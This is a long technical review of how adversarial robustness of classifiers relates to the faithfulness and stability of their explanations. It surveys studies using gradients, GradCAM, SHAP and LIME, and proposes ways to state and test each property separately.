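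Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 photographs with and without adversarial training. After ordinary training, the network classified 79% of unaltered test photographs correctly, but none after PGD changed their pixel values by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. After adversarial training, it classified 65% of the unaltered photographs and 35% of the altered ones correctly.

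Adversarial training changes the weights, and probably also what the network relies on, so comparing explanations before and after it means comparing two different classifiers. A better score afterwards may mean that the explainer has become more accurate, or that the new network is easier to explain.

### Gradients that highlight the right part of the picture

The best evidence for a link between evasion robustness and faithfulness dates from 2021. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, examined whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the ones that matter most. They adapted the remove-and-retrain test. In one copy of the data they kept only the top-ranked k% of each picture's pixels, and in another only the bottom-ranked k%. They then trained a new network on each copy and compared the accuracies:

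DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels the explainer ranks lowest are more useful than those it ranks highest.

For ordinary ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever k was below 40%. This means gradients did worse than a random ranking, whereas Hooker and colleagues had found them no better than one. For adversarially trained networks, the score was positive. On photographs of house numbers, with 10% of the pixels kept, ordinary networks also had positive scores, but adversarially trained networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher. Training against larger alterations raised the scores further on all four datasets tested.

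Like remove-and-retrain, DiffROAR can give an explainer a high score for highlighting informative pixels that the original network didn't use. Shah and colleagues therefore also built a data set, BlockMNIST, in which they knew what the network had to use. Each picture consists of two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a patch of lines that is the same in both classes. The digit is in the top block in half the pictures.

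Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the patch left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks were relying on the digit. Yet only the adversarially trained networks had gradients that highlighted the digit alone, as the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted the patch.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradients highlighted the patch because other pictures had a digit in that position, an effect they called feature leakage. When they made a version of the dataset with every digit at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved that feature leakage can occur in an infinitely wide network trained on a simpler version of the data.

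In the simplest case tested, each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are zero. Suppose a classifier adds the first five numbers and checks whether the sum is positive. If the third number is +1, the gradient gives equal credit to all five positions. But setting the third number to zero lowers the score from 1 to 0, while setting any of the others to zero changes nothing, so the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of deleting a number. It is correct about small changes, because raising the first number slightly would raise the score.

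An adversary can exploit those empty positions. If each number may change by up to 0.35, lowering all five takes the sum from 1 to −0.75 and changes the class. The attack fails if the classifier ignores any number between −0.35 and 0.35, because the third number can't fall below 0.65 and the other four stay within the ignored range. The gradient of this modified classifier is zero at the empty positions, so a gradient explanation includes only the third number.

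Shah and colleagues trained a network to withstand changes of 0.35 on this data, and its gradients singled out the right position. They did not settle how adversarial training reduces leakage in general, but a cut-off like this one is a possible mechanism. Here a single change makes the classifier harder to evade and its gradient more faithful when tested by deletion.

However, the gain is specific to gradients. The first classifier is easy to evade, but an explainer that deletes one number at a time would still correctly identify the third number. A faithful explanation of that classifier was therefore available, and the gradient was a poor way to find it.

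### Gradients and the nearest decision boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) explained the same pattern geometrically in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. A decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie, and its normal is the direction at right angles to it, which is the shortest way across. The gradient of a linear classifier points along the normal everywhere, but a ReLU network is linear only in pieces, so its gradient at an input describes only the piece containing that input. If the nearest boundary lies in another piece, the gradient may point towards a boundary that doesn't exist.

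Wang and colleagues showed that this error is small when the gradient changes slowly. Suppose that, near a photograph x, the change in the gradient g is never more than λ times the change in the input. Let x′ be the nearest point on the boundary and n the normal there. Since n is the gradient at x′,

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖

The condition on λ requires explanations to be stable, and the result does not directly concern evasion. Wang and colleagues connected stability to evasion robustness by citing earlier work in which the two had improved together. Evasion robustness alone loosens the bound, because it moves the boundary further away. If λ is 0.1 and the boundary is at a distance of 2, the gradient and the normal differ by at most 0.2. If training moves the boundary to a distance of 6, the limit rises to 0.6 unless λ falls as well.

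They tested the prediction on ResNet50 networks, using 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they ran several attacks to find the closest adversarial example, then measured the distance between the gradient there and the gradient at the photograph. The average distance was 8.48 for an ordinary network, 2.25 for one trained against changes of up to 4 brightness steps per pixel, and 1.61 for one trained against changes of up to 8. The lowest average, 0.41, came from a network trained against changes limited in overall size.

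These distances depend on the length of the gradients as well as their direction. Two gradients at right angles are about 8.5 apart if each has length 6, but only 0.41 apart if each has length 0.29. Adversarial training could therefore produce figures like these just by shrinking the gradients, and comparing angles would give better evidence of alignment.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much of an explanation's total score fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. For the plain gradient, this share rose from 47% in the ordinary network to 60% in the network with the lowest distance, and for integrated gradients it rose from 50% to 65%. The overlap between the box and the pixels with positive scores hardly changed. Both measures concern plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a network may well rely on the background. Wang and colleagues chose them over tests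 of whether the scores match the network's output, and acknowledged that the boxes are imperfect.

They also improved the explanation without changing the classifier, so the network remained exactly as easy to evade. On the ordinary network, an explainer that averages the gradient between the photograph and its nearest adversarial example put 54% of its score inside the box, compared with 50% for integrated gradients.

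### Changing the explanations but not the evasion robustness

Chen, Huang and colleagues tested whether evasion robustness and explanation stability depend on each other. To test the explanations, they used an attack that alters one picture to make its heat map resemble another picture's. They measured the squared distance between the two maps after the attack and counted a larger distance as better explanation robustness.

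They first used TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable strength. As they raised the strength from zero to the highest setting, accuracy under an evasion attack rose from 0% to 34.9%, but the explanations hardly became more stable in relative terms. The remaining distance between maps nearly doubled, from 6.2 to 11.6 (all distances are in units of 10⁻⁷), while the distance before the attack also grew, from 10.4 to 18.6. The attacker closed about 40% of the gap in the ordinary network and 38% in the most strongly trained one.

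For the main experiment they added a term to adversarial training:

L = L_class(f(x_adv), y) + λ‖I(x + ζ) − I(x)‖²

The first part is the usual error on an attacked picture x_adv. In the second part, I(x) is the heat map, computed with gradient × input, and ζ is random noise. A positive λ penalises heat maps that change when noise is added to the picture, and a negative λ rewards them. These are the results for the small network on CIFAR-10.

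| Training | Distance before attack | Distance after attack | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Accuracy, evasion attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.4 | 6.2 | 79.1 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 16.9 | 6.9 | 64.9 | 35.1 |
| Adversarial, changing maps penalised | 3.6 | 1.3 | 64.9 | 35.3 |
| Adversarial, changing maps rewarded | 19.0 | 7.6 | 64.6 | 34.9 |

The penalty reduced the remaining distance by more than four fifths, so explanation robustness fell sharply by the measure that Chen, Huang and colleagues used. Evasion robustness barely changed, with accuracy under the evasion attack staying within a fifth of a percentage point.

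Training heat maps to stay the same made them less robust, probably because the measure depends on how spread out the maps are. Suppose the scores in each map add up to 1. If two maps each put their whole score on a single, different pixel, the squared distance between them is 2. If each map instead spreads its score evenly over ten pixels, with none in common, the squared distance is 20 × 0.1² = 0.2. The penalty produced more spread-out maps, so the attacker started much closer to the target.

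By the usual definition, the penalty may have made the explanations more stable. The attack reduced the distance by 2.3 with the penalty, compared with 10.0 after plain adversarial training, and the explanation loss curved less in an analysis of second derivatives. The paper inconsistently calls the effect a loss of explanation robustness in its introduction and a gain in its conclusion. The main finding holds either way, because the behaviour of the explanations changed a great deal while the networks remained equally easy to evade.

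The separation was similarly clear on CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, but not on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, where the penalty raised the small network's accuracy under attack from 74% to 87%. Those figures are suspect, because plain adversarial training gave that network 74% accuracy on attacked pictures but only 63% on unaltered ones. Accuracy under attack should not be the higher of the two, since an attacker can always leave a picture unaltered. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, rewarding changes left accuracy under attack at 29% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 67% to 39%, so the networks being compared differed in more than their explanations.

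### Which training protects which output

Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, asked the practical question of how a developer can protect a classifier's decisions and explanations together. They worked with GradCAM, which builds its heat map from the activations in the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer consists of many grids of activations, or channels. For a class c, the map is

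Σ w_k a_k, summed over the channels k

where a_k is the grid of activations in channel k and w_k is the average gradient of the score for c with respect to that grid. GradCAM then enlarges the result to the size of the picture.

Their networks classified at least 91.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly but had no resistance to attack. In one test, attacks changed the decision on nearly every photograph while leaving the heat map almost unchanged. In another, 99.3% of attacks both changed the decision and imposed a chosen heat map.

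Hahnemann and colleagues then compared three forms of ordinary adversarial training with a version of each that also trains on attacked explanations. The simplest of these versions minimises

L = CE(f(x̃), y) + λ · d(h(x̃), h₀(x))

where CE is the classification error on the attacked picture x̃, h is the heat map of the network in training, h₀ is the heat map of the original network and d is the distance between them.

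Ordinary adversarial training protected explanations very well, even better than defences designed for the purpose. It was also faster, taking about a minute and a half in an illustrative comparison, while the explanation-aware versions took about ten minutes. The protection extended to types of attack and target heat maps that the developer had not prepared for. However, all the defences lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, by 5 to 22 percentage points.

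Protection carried over much less well in the other direction, from explanations to predictions. Two of the existing defences, ATEX and CRC, train a network only to keep its explanations steady. Networks trained this way had less than 10% accuracy under an ordinary evasion attack, compared with more than 40% for networks given ordinary adversarial training.

The difference probably comes from how these defences choose their training pictures. ATEX alters pictures at right angles to the gradient, which hardly changes the output. CRC uses random alterations, whose effects on the output mostly cancel across thousands of pixels. Neither trains the network much on the alterations an evader would choose. Ordinary adversarial training plausibly does well because the activations that make up a GradCAM map also produce the decision, so training that keeps them steady should help both the map and the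 decision.

This is good evidence that robustness to evasion can also make explanations more stable, for one explainer, one type of network and one collection of small photographs. It doesn't contradict the result of Chen, Huang and colleagues, who showed that explanations can also change separately once adversarial training is in place.

Neither study establishes that the explanations became more faithful. Hahnemann and colleagues report a score they call fidelity, but it measures how closely the new network's heat maps match the original network's on unaltered pictures. They introduced it because a network with the same heat map for every picture would be perfectly stable, but its explanations would be useless. However, if adversarial training has changed what the network relies on, a faithful heat map should change too. A defence that forces the new heat maps to match the old ones may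 therefore produce maps that accurately explain the original network but not the new one.

### Changed decisions with steady explanations

If a stable explanation reliably indicated robustness to evasion, an attack that changed the decision would usually change the explanation too. Zhang and colleagues found exceptions for photographs in 2018. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* looked for exceptions in classifiers of time series, such as heart recordings.

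The study measured how often an attack produced a chosen wrong class and how well the explanation of the altered series matched a reference explanation, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The table shows results for one explainer, TimeX++, on an artificial data set and heart recordings.

| Alteration | Artificial: wrong class (%) | Artificial: match | Heart: wrong class (%) | Heart: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
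| Random changes | 1.4 | 0.786 | 9.3 | 0.636 |
| Ordinary evasion (PGD) | 84.6 | 0.258 | 94.6 | 0.639 |
| Joint attack on decision and explanation | 84.8 | 0.845 | 95.1 | 0.713 |

On the artificial data, ordinary evasion disturbed the explanations so badly that someone monitoring them might have noticed the attack. The joint attack produced the wrong class just as often, but its explanations matched the reference better than those produced after random changes. On the heart recordings, explanations matched the reference about as well after ordinary evasion as after random changes, so an attacker would hardly need to worry about the explanation.

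The study used two kinds of reference. If a data set came with marks showing which stretch of the series determines the class, the study used those marks. A close match then measures plausibility, because it means that the explanation looks right for the original series. For the other data sets, the study used the explainer's output for the unaltered series, so the match measures stability.

Either way, the results provide little evidence about faithfulness. The classifier may still have relied on the highlighted stretch after the alteration, but as evidence for a different class, in which case the explanation is true of both versions. Deleting that stretch from the altered series would help test this, because the probability of the wrong class should fall if the explanation is right.

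### Training for several properties at once

Other researchers train for all of these properties together. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combine four terms:

L = L_cls + λ₁L_adv + λ₂L_egl + λ₃L_reg

The first is the ordinary classification error. L_adv penalises any change in the predicted probabilities or the GradCAM map when a picture is attacked. L_egl penalises heat maps that differ from a mask marking the region the network is supposed to use, and L_reg trains the network on blends of pictures.

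Chen, Chen and colleagues tested the method on eight data sets with a distribution shift between the training and test data. They report higher accuracy than competing methods on unaltered pictures and a 37% gain on attacked ones, though training took 16% longer. They also report explanations that better reflect how the network decides, as measured by comprehensiveness and ablation sufficiency. The study covers evasion, distribution shift and faithfulness on the same networks, which is rare.

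But when training rewards several properties at once, a joint improvement doesn't show that one causes the others. Chen, Chen and colleagues treat the properties as separate. They warn that a network's heat maps can be very stable and still highlight a misleading region, so they added a term for the region as well as one for stability.

Training can also raise comprehensiveness without improving the explainer, by making the classifier rely on a smaller region of the input. Suppose two spam filters both give a message a score of 4, which is a spam probability of 0.982. One filter gets the whole score from a single word, and the other gets 1 from each of four words. An explainer that uses the exact weights picks out one top word for each filter. Deleting that word lowers the first filter's probability to 0.5, a comprehensiveness of 0.48, but lowers the second filter's only to 0.953, a comprehensiveness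 of 0.03, even though both explanations are correct.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the 2026 comparison of methods that steer a classifier's explanations, tests robustness only to distribution shift. One of those methods could improve this robustness while lowering the fidelity score, so choosing the model that is most robust to a shift is not a reliable way to get more faithful explanations. The experiment also doesn't show that this robustness protects against evasion, because nobody searched for inputs that would make the classifier fail.

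### How distinct properties can be correlated

The correlations are real, but they come mainly from a single method, adversarial training, and from explainers that use the network's gradients or activations. Adversarial training changes the shape of the function that the network computes. That shape affects both how easily an attacker can change the decision and how much the gradient varies from one picture to the next, so the two will often improve together even if neither causes the other.

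Earlier examples show that a classifier can have either robustness or a stable explanation without the other. The classifier that adds up 3,072 faint deviations is easy to evade, but it has the same gradient for every picture, so its gradient explanation is perfectly stable and describes the sum exactly. The network whose score for "dog" is the larger of two pixel values can be robust even where its gradient explanation is unstable. If it needs a score above 0.5 to answer "dog", it keeps that answer for a photograph with values of 1.00 and 0.99 under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel.

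Developers can therefore reasonably use adversarial training to get steadier GradCAM maps, though they lose some accuracy. But steady explanations don't imply that a network is hard to evade, since ATEX and CRC were designed to produce steady explanations and left the networks easy to evade.

The link between evasion robustness and faithfulness is the least settled, because most of these studies measured stability or plausibility instead. BlockMNIST comes closest to a fair test, since the experimenter knows which part of the picture decides the class. A more decisive version would train networks on such pictures at several strengths of adversarial training, each with and without a separate penalty for explanations that change. It would measure all three properties on every network, and include an explainer that deletes parts of the picture instead of using gradients. If only the gradient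 explanations became more faithful as evasion robustness rose, adversarial training would have improved those explanations without making the networks easier to explain by deletion. If the deletion-based explanations also became more faithful, there would be much stronger evidence than there is now that robust classifiers are easier to explain.

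## How to state and test the properties separately

An experimenter can test faithfulness, evasion robustness and explanation stability separately only after stating them as three different claims. Published work is little help here because researchers use the same few words for all three.

### Several names for one property, and one name for several

In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected the formulas researchers use to score explanations and sorted them by what they measure. They warn that different papers may call the same property robustness, stability or even fidelity. "Fidelity" is especially confusing because most researchers use it to mean faithfulness.

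The word "robustness" can also cover several properties. The survey lists five changes an experimenter might make to test whether an explanation is robust: a small random change to the input, the most damaging change to the input, a change to a single attribute of the input (such as a person's gender), a change to the model's weights, and a change to the explainer's own settings. A good explanation should change under some of these. For example, replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers should change the explanation a great deal, because it now describes a different network. A heat map that looks the same afterwards can't be showing what the trained network had learned.

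"Adversarial sensitivity" has two meanings. Manna and Sett use it for how much an explanation changes when an attack changes the decision, and they want it to be high. Subhash and colleagues use it for how often someone who tampers with a model's weights can make its explanations misleading, which should be low.

Another measure in the survey, "subset-robustness", comes from a 2020 paper by Hsieh and colleagues. It is the size of the smallest change r that alters the decision when only the features named by the explanation may change:

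min ‖r‖ such that F(x + r) ≠ F(x), with r_i = 0 for every feature i that the explanation does not name

If the named features matter, a small change to them should be enough to change the classifier's output, so a low value counts in the explanation's favour. Despite its name, this measure is therefore a test of faithfulness.

Subset-robustness also depends on how easy the classifier is to evade. If the only allowed change is to misspell words, the explanation "winner, prize" has a subset-robustness of 2 for the basic spam filter. The explanation is equally faithful to the spell-checking filter but has no finite subset-robustness for it. To use this measure as evidence of faithfulness, an experimenter has to compare the named features with random ones on the same classifier.

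### What a complete claim includes

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent definition of faithfulness to start from. It defines an attribution as faithful, relative to a model, an intervention family and a tolerance ξ, if the attribution meets two conditions, agreement and validity.

Agreement means that the attribution predicts what interventions do. Let Δ be the observed change in the output score after an intervention, and Δ̂ the change that the attribution predicts without running the model on the altered input. Then

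|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

For "winner prize free", the basic filter's exact word scores are 3, 2 and 1. Based on these scores, deleting "winner" and "prize" should lower the total by 5. It does, from 4 to −1, so the prediction error is zero.

Whether an explanation passes a faithfulness test can depend on which interventions the test uses. Suppose the filter that flags any message containing "free" or "gratis" outputs 1 for flagged and 0 for not flagged. If a message contains both words, deleting either one changes nothing, so an explainer that deletes one word at a time scores both words 0. Those scores correctly predict the effect of deleting any one word. They also predict that deleting both words will change nothing, but the output then drops from 1 to 0, so the prediction is as wrong as it can be.

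Validity means that the model's training covered the altered inputs. Madsen and colleagues trained their language model to fill in masked words, so its training covered texts with masked words. Hase and colleagues similarly trained classifiers on texts with most of the words missing.

It seems better to report validity alongside faithfulness than to include it in the definition of faithfulness. Few ordinary classifiers are trained on texts with words deleted, so under the strict definition most deletion-based explanations of them could not be faithful, even if they predicted the effect of every deletion exactly. Such explanations are true, though their readers may care less about how a classifier handles inputs it was never meant to receive, but an adversary may send those inputs.

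A complete claim must also specify the set of inputs, which the definition leaves out. The definition also doesn't say whether the tolerance applies on average or to every removal, and the claim should, since worst-case ablation can expose errors that cancel in an average.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar checklist, which describes an interpretability task by the questions an explanation has to answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and the measure of error. If several allowed explanations have equally low error, the data can't single out one of them, so a researcher can claim to have found an explanation of the decision but not the only one.

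A claim of evasion robustness is about a classifier and a set of inputs, not an explainer. It must also specify the allowed changes to those inputs, including any limit on their size, and what the adversary knows. The adversary might have the classifier's weights, see only its probabilities, or learn only whether a message arrived, as in Graham-Cumming's attack on his own filter.

Unless a solver has proved the claim, the writer should also describe the attack and give the number of queries, because a failed search doesn't prove that no allowed change works. For example: "We tested the classifier on 1,000 film reviews. The attacker saw the predicted probabilities, could replace up to five words per review with synonyms from a fixed list, and made 500 queries per review. The attack changed 24% of the classifier's correct decisions."

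*Explanation stability.* This claim names a classifier, an explainer, a set of inputs, the allowed changes and a distance d between explanations. It covers only altered inputs that receive the same decision:

max of d(E(x′), E(x)) over allowed x′ with F(x′) = F(x)

Subhash and colleagues point out that without the condition on the decision, a limit on how fast explanations may change would keep them steady even when the prediction changes.

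As with ablation, an average can hide the worst case. If an explanation changes by 0.02 under each of 99 alterations and by 0.90 under one more, the average change is only about 0.03.

### Three vague sentences, rewritten

"The explanation is robust" could be a claim about the classifier, the explainer, or the explanation's results in ablation tests. If the writer means explanation stability, a complete statement might be: "We searched for replacements of up to two words that kept classifier A's decision, using 200 queries per review. For 95% of the 500 reviews, every replacement we found left a rank correlation of at least 0.8 between LIME's old and new word scores."

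A reader told that "the circuit survived adversarial testing" can't tell whether the adversary altered photographs or switched off units. If the adversary switched off units (adversarial ablation), the writer could say, "On 1,000 photographs of dogs, a search of 320 steps per photograph found no combination of units outside the circuit whose removal changed the decision."

"The attack fooled the explainer" is the most tempting of the three because it sounds like an observation, but often the experimenter has observed only that the heat map changed. Showing that the new map is wrong takes a second measurement, such as the deletion test in this example: "The alteration left the decision at 'dog' and reduced the overlap between the two heat maps to 0.2. Deleting the pixels that the new map ranked highest lowered the probability of 'dog' no more than deleting random pixels did."

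### A fidelity score that rewards the wrong explanation

A precise formula doesn't help if its author misreads it. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, tested SHAP and LIME on classifiers that predict levels of malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar from 83 features. They replaced the k features that an explainer ranked highest with their average values, and calculated

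F_k = 1 − |f(x) − f(x∖k)| / (|f(x)| + ε)

Here x∖k is the altered input, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the replacement doesn't change the output, the fraction is zero and the fidelity is 1. If it lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.09, the fidelity is 0.10. A high score means the named features hardly mattered.

Ralinirina and colleagues give the opposite reading: a fidelity near 1 means removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction, and a score near 0 means the model doesn't rely on them. Later in the same paragraph, however, they read the formula correctly, noting that the scores move close to 1 if a very confident model barely reacts to losing important features.

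For their neural network, LIME's fidelity was 0.984 with three features removed and 0.734 with 82 removed. Removing more features normally changes the output more, so the score must fall as the change grows, which is the reading the printed formula gives. SHAP's score with 82 features removed was almost identical, at 0.735, which makes sense because there was hardly anything left on which the two explainers could differ.

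Ralinirina and colleagues follow the formula but misinterpret the result. Replacing LIME's top three features changed the network's output by only 1.6% on average, yet they take LIME's score of 0.984 as evidence that those features are important to the network. Replacing SHAP's top three changed the output by 16.1%, but SHAP got the lower score, 0.839.

The mistake also affects their main result, a Trust Score that averages fidelity with robustness (how little the explanation changes when noise is added to the input). For the neural network, LIME has a Trust Score of 0.812 and SHAP has 0.729. Replacing each fidelity F with 1 − F, so that a larger effect raises the explainer's score, gives about 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP, which reverses their order.

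Another result is hard to interpret because the study reports no scores for random features. For one of the tree-based classifiers, fidelity was about 0.620 for both explainers, with either 3 or 82 features removed. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to an overconfident model, for which the score can no longer be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. But the scores would also be the same if three features had all the influence and both explainers had found them. Removing three random features would help to decide between these possibilities.

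A toy case would have exposed the misreading. If someone adds the word "hello", which has no weight in the basic spam filter, to the message "winner prize free", an explanation that lists only "hello" gets a perfect fidelity of 1, while one that lists "winner" and "prize" gets 0.27. Anyone designing a score for explanations can run a check like this in a few minutes, using one explanation known to be right and one known to be wrong.

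### An experiment with two classifiers

An experimenter can measure the three properties separately by comparing two classifiers that are equally accurate but differ in how easy they are to evade, using the same explainer for both. Film-review sentences of about 20 words are convenient because they are short enough for thorough searches.

1. *Choose the classifiers.* Train several networks in the ordinary way and several on attacked texts. Training on attacked texts often lowers accuracy, so pick a pair, A and B, that score about the same on a validation set. Then test them on new sentences that both classify correctly.
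2. *Fix the claims.* Before running anything, write down how words will be removed, the list of synonyms the attacker may use, the limit of five replacements, the number of queries, and the distance between explanations.
3. *Run the ablation tests.* Ask the explainer for the five most influential words in each sentence. Measure comprehensiveness and ablation sufficiency for those words, and for five words drawn at random.
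4. *Measure evasion.* Attack each classifier directly, with the same limits, because texts altered to fool one may fail against the other.
5. *Measure stability.* Run a second search that tries to change the explanation and rejects any text that changes the decision. Leftover texts from failed evasions are a poor substitute, because the evader was not trying to move the explanation.
6. *Repeat the ablation tests on the altered texts.*
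7. *Restrict the evader.* Let the attacker replace only the five named words, then only five random words, and compare how often each attack works.

Comprehensiveness depends partly on how many words a classifier relies on, as the earlier filters with one and four influential words showed, so it also helps to find the best possible score for each classifier. There are 15,504 ways to choose five words from 20, few enough to try them all on a sample of sentences. The useful measure is where the explainer's score falls between the random score and the best one.

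Results can also look meaningful by chance. Méloux and colleagues take their title from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and got apparently significant brain activity from the standard analysis. In a machine-learning counterpart, Méloux and colleagues fed 300 film-review sentences to an untrained BERT network with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the network's activations could still predict the reviews' sentiment better than chance.

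One suggested test is to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network, though its proponents admit that beating the random copy is a very low bar. When an explanation scores each word, the comparison shows whether those scores depend on anything the network learned. It can't establish that the scores are faithful, because an explainer may also describe a random network accurately.

Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to report uncertainty with every explanation, as medical researchers do for drug effects. With 400 sentences, a measured evasion rate of 78% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. That margin accounts only for the choice of sentences. Networks trained from different random starts can be equally accurate but rely on different words, so testing a claim about a training method requires several networks trained with each method being compared.

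### What ablation on altered texts can show

When an attack changes only the explanation, deleting the newly named words from the altered text helps show whether the classifier now relies on different words too. If deleting them lowers the probability much more than deleting random words does, the new explanation passes the test, which suggests that the classifier's reliance changed. If the drop is no larger than for random words, the attack made the explainer name the wrong words.

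The test is more informative if the experimenter also deletes the words in the positions named by the old explanation.

| New words | Old positions | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| large fall | small fall | the classifier now relies on different words |
| small fall | large fall | the classifier's reliance hardly changed, and the explainer was misled |
| large fall | large fall | both lists contain influential words, and the explainer switched between near-equals or redundant ones |
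| small fall | small fall | the explainer missed the new reliance, or this kind of removal reveals little on these texts |

The earlier replacement of "prize" with "award" in the basic filter fits the third row, since deleting either the old or the new pair of words greatly lowers the spam probability. Deleting the remaining pair, "award" and "free", lowers it by only 0.193 because the filter relied mostly on "winner" all along.

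The experimenter can run the same test on texts that evaded the classifier, using the probability of the new, wrong class, as suggested earlier for altered time series. But many attacks stop as soon as the decision changes, which leaves the wrong class with a probability barely above one half. Deleting almost any word may then restore the right answer. The experimenter can measure this effect by deleting random words from the same text for comparison, and can reduce it by continuing each attack until the wrong class reaches, say, 70%.

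### Reading the results

The numbers in this table are invented. The ablation scores are averages, and each search had the same limits for both classifiers.

| Invented results | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered texts | 88% | 88% |
| Comprehensiveness: named / random / best five words | 0.46 / 0.08 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.06 / 0.35 |
| Ablation sufficiency: named / random words | 0.05 / 0.37 | 0.09 / 0.35 |
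| Evasion success | 78% | 24% |
| Rank correlation of word scores after the worst change found, same decision | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Comprehensiveness on those altered texts: new / old / random words | 0.41 / 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.29 / 0.24 / 0.06 |
| Evasion success using only named / random words | 61% / 14% | 13% / 4% |

The explainer gets 86% of the way from the random score to the best one on both classifiers, so its explanations are about equally faithful by this test, even though its raw comprehensiveness score is higher on A. A is still more than three times as easy to evade, which would support the view that the properties are separate. If the explainer had got 86% of the way on B but only 30% on A, that would suggest it works better on classifiers that are harder to evade. Repeating the experiment with another type of explainer would show whether that advantage is general.

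The explanations of A are also less stable. But on the altered texts, deleting the new words lowers A's confidence by 0.41, while deleting the words in the old positions lowers it by 0.17. The explainer therefore seems to have followed a real change in what A relies on. If the two drops had been reversed, the same correlation of 0.41 would have been evidence against the explainer.

In the last row, replacing only the named words evades A far more often than replacing random ones, so A's explanations would be useful to an attacker. The lower figures for B are only weak evidence against its explanations, because few replacements of any kind work on B, and replacing the named words still works more often than replacing random ones. If replacing the named words had worked no better than replacing random ones on A, there would have been reason to doubt A's explanations, or to suspect that the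 synonym list had no good substitutes for those words.

### An intrusion-detection study with separate tests

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) treated explanation quality and evasion as separate parts of one study. It used four data sets to examine classifiers that sort network traffic records into normal activity and attacks. It also adapted four explainers to the rules of network traffic. For example, it repaired LIME's altered copies of a record so that no copy's minimum packet size exceeded its average packet size.

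One module measured the quality of explanations on ordinary records. Its faithfulness score is the correlation between the size of a feature's attribution and how much the true class's score falls when the feature is replaced by its average value. Repeatability is the overlap in top features between runs of the explainer on the same record.

Another module attacked a neural network with FGSM and PGD, then repaired any records that broke the rules. With a limit of ε = 0.1, the repair lowered the success rate of FGSM from 63.7% to 51.5% and that of PGD from 74.6% to 58.8%. The module also compared explanations before and after FGSM and repair, on a scale where 1 means the attributions point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

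| Adapted explainer | Faithfulness | Repeatability | Similarity after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.123 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.452 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.413 |
| LIME | −0.07 | 0.46 | 0.132 |

SHAP has the highest faithfulness score and the lowest similarity after an attack. It is also perfectly repeatable, so testing stability only by running the explainer twice would not reveal the problem.

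The similarity scores don't quite measure explanation stability, because El-Mahmoud and colleagues don't state that the decision must stay the same. At ε = 0.1, about half of the attacks on correctly classified records still changed the decision after repair, so SHAP's explanations may have changed because the network's decision did. An ablation test on the attacked records would help settle this, but the attack module compares attributions without running one.

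The evasion rates also come from attackers who ignored the rules and whose records were repaired afterwards. An attacker who knew the rules could search only among records that already obey them. El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave that attack for future work, so the lower rates don't show how well the repair would work against an attacker who expected it.

### Whether users need only a combined score

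Someone who runs a spam filter might object that measuring the properties separately is useful only to researchers. The owner acts on the decision and the explanation together, and an error in either is a problem, so they might find a single score for the whole system more useful. Ralinirina and colleagues offer their Trust Score for this reason, but they accept that it loses detail and that the right weights depend on the setting.

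Averaging the properties is a poor way to get a single score, because a high value on one can hide a failure on another. An explainer that gives the same explanation for every message scores 1.00 for stability. If it scores 0.40 for faithfulness, its average is 0.70, the same as an explainer that scores 0.70 on both. El-Mahmoud and colleagues keep their scores separate so that a good result in one module can't make up for a bad one elsewhere. An owner who wants a single answer can set a minimum for each property and check whether the system meets them all.

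The separate scores also show which part to fix. In the invented results, classifier A has a good explainer, but attackers can evade the classifier 78% of the time. Replacing the explainer would not lower that figure.

Different users also need different things from an explanation. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant, who needs every listed feature to make a real difference, with a scientist studying proteins, who can discard a few false leads but doesn't want to miss a true one. A combined score with fixed weights can't suit both.

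The objection is right about one kind of failure, in which an attacker changes the decision while keeping the explanation the same. A stability test never counts this failure because it considers only texts whose decision stays the same. This attack matters most if the filter's owner uses explanations to spot suspicious messages. In that case, the experimenter should report, alongside the three separate results, the share of messages for which an allowed change alters the decision but leaves the explanation within a stated distance of the original.
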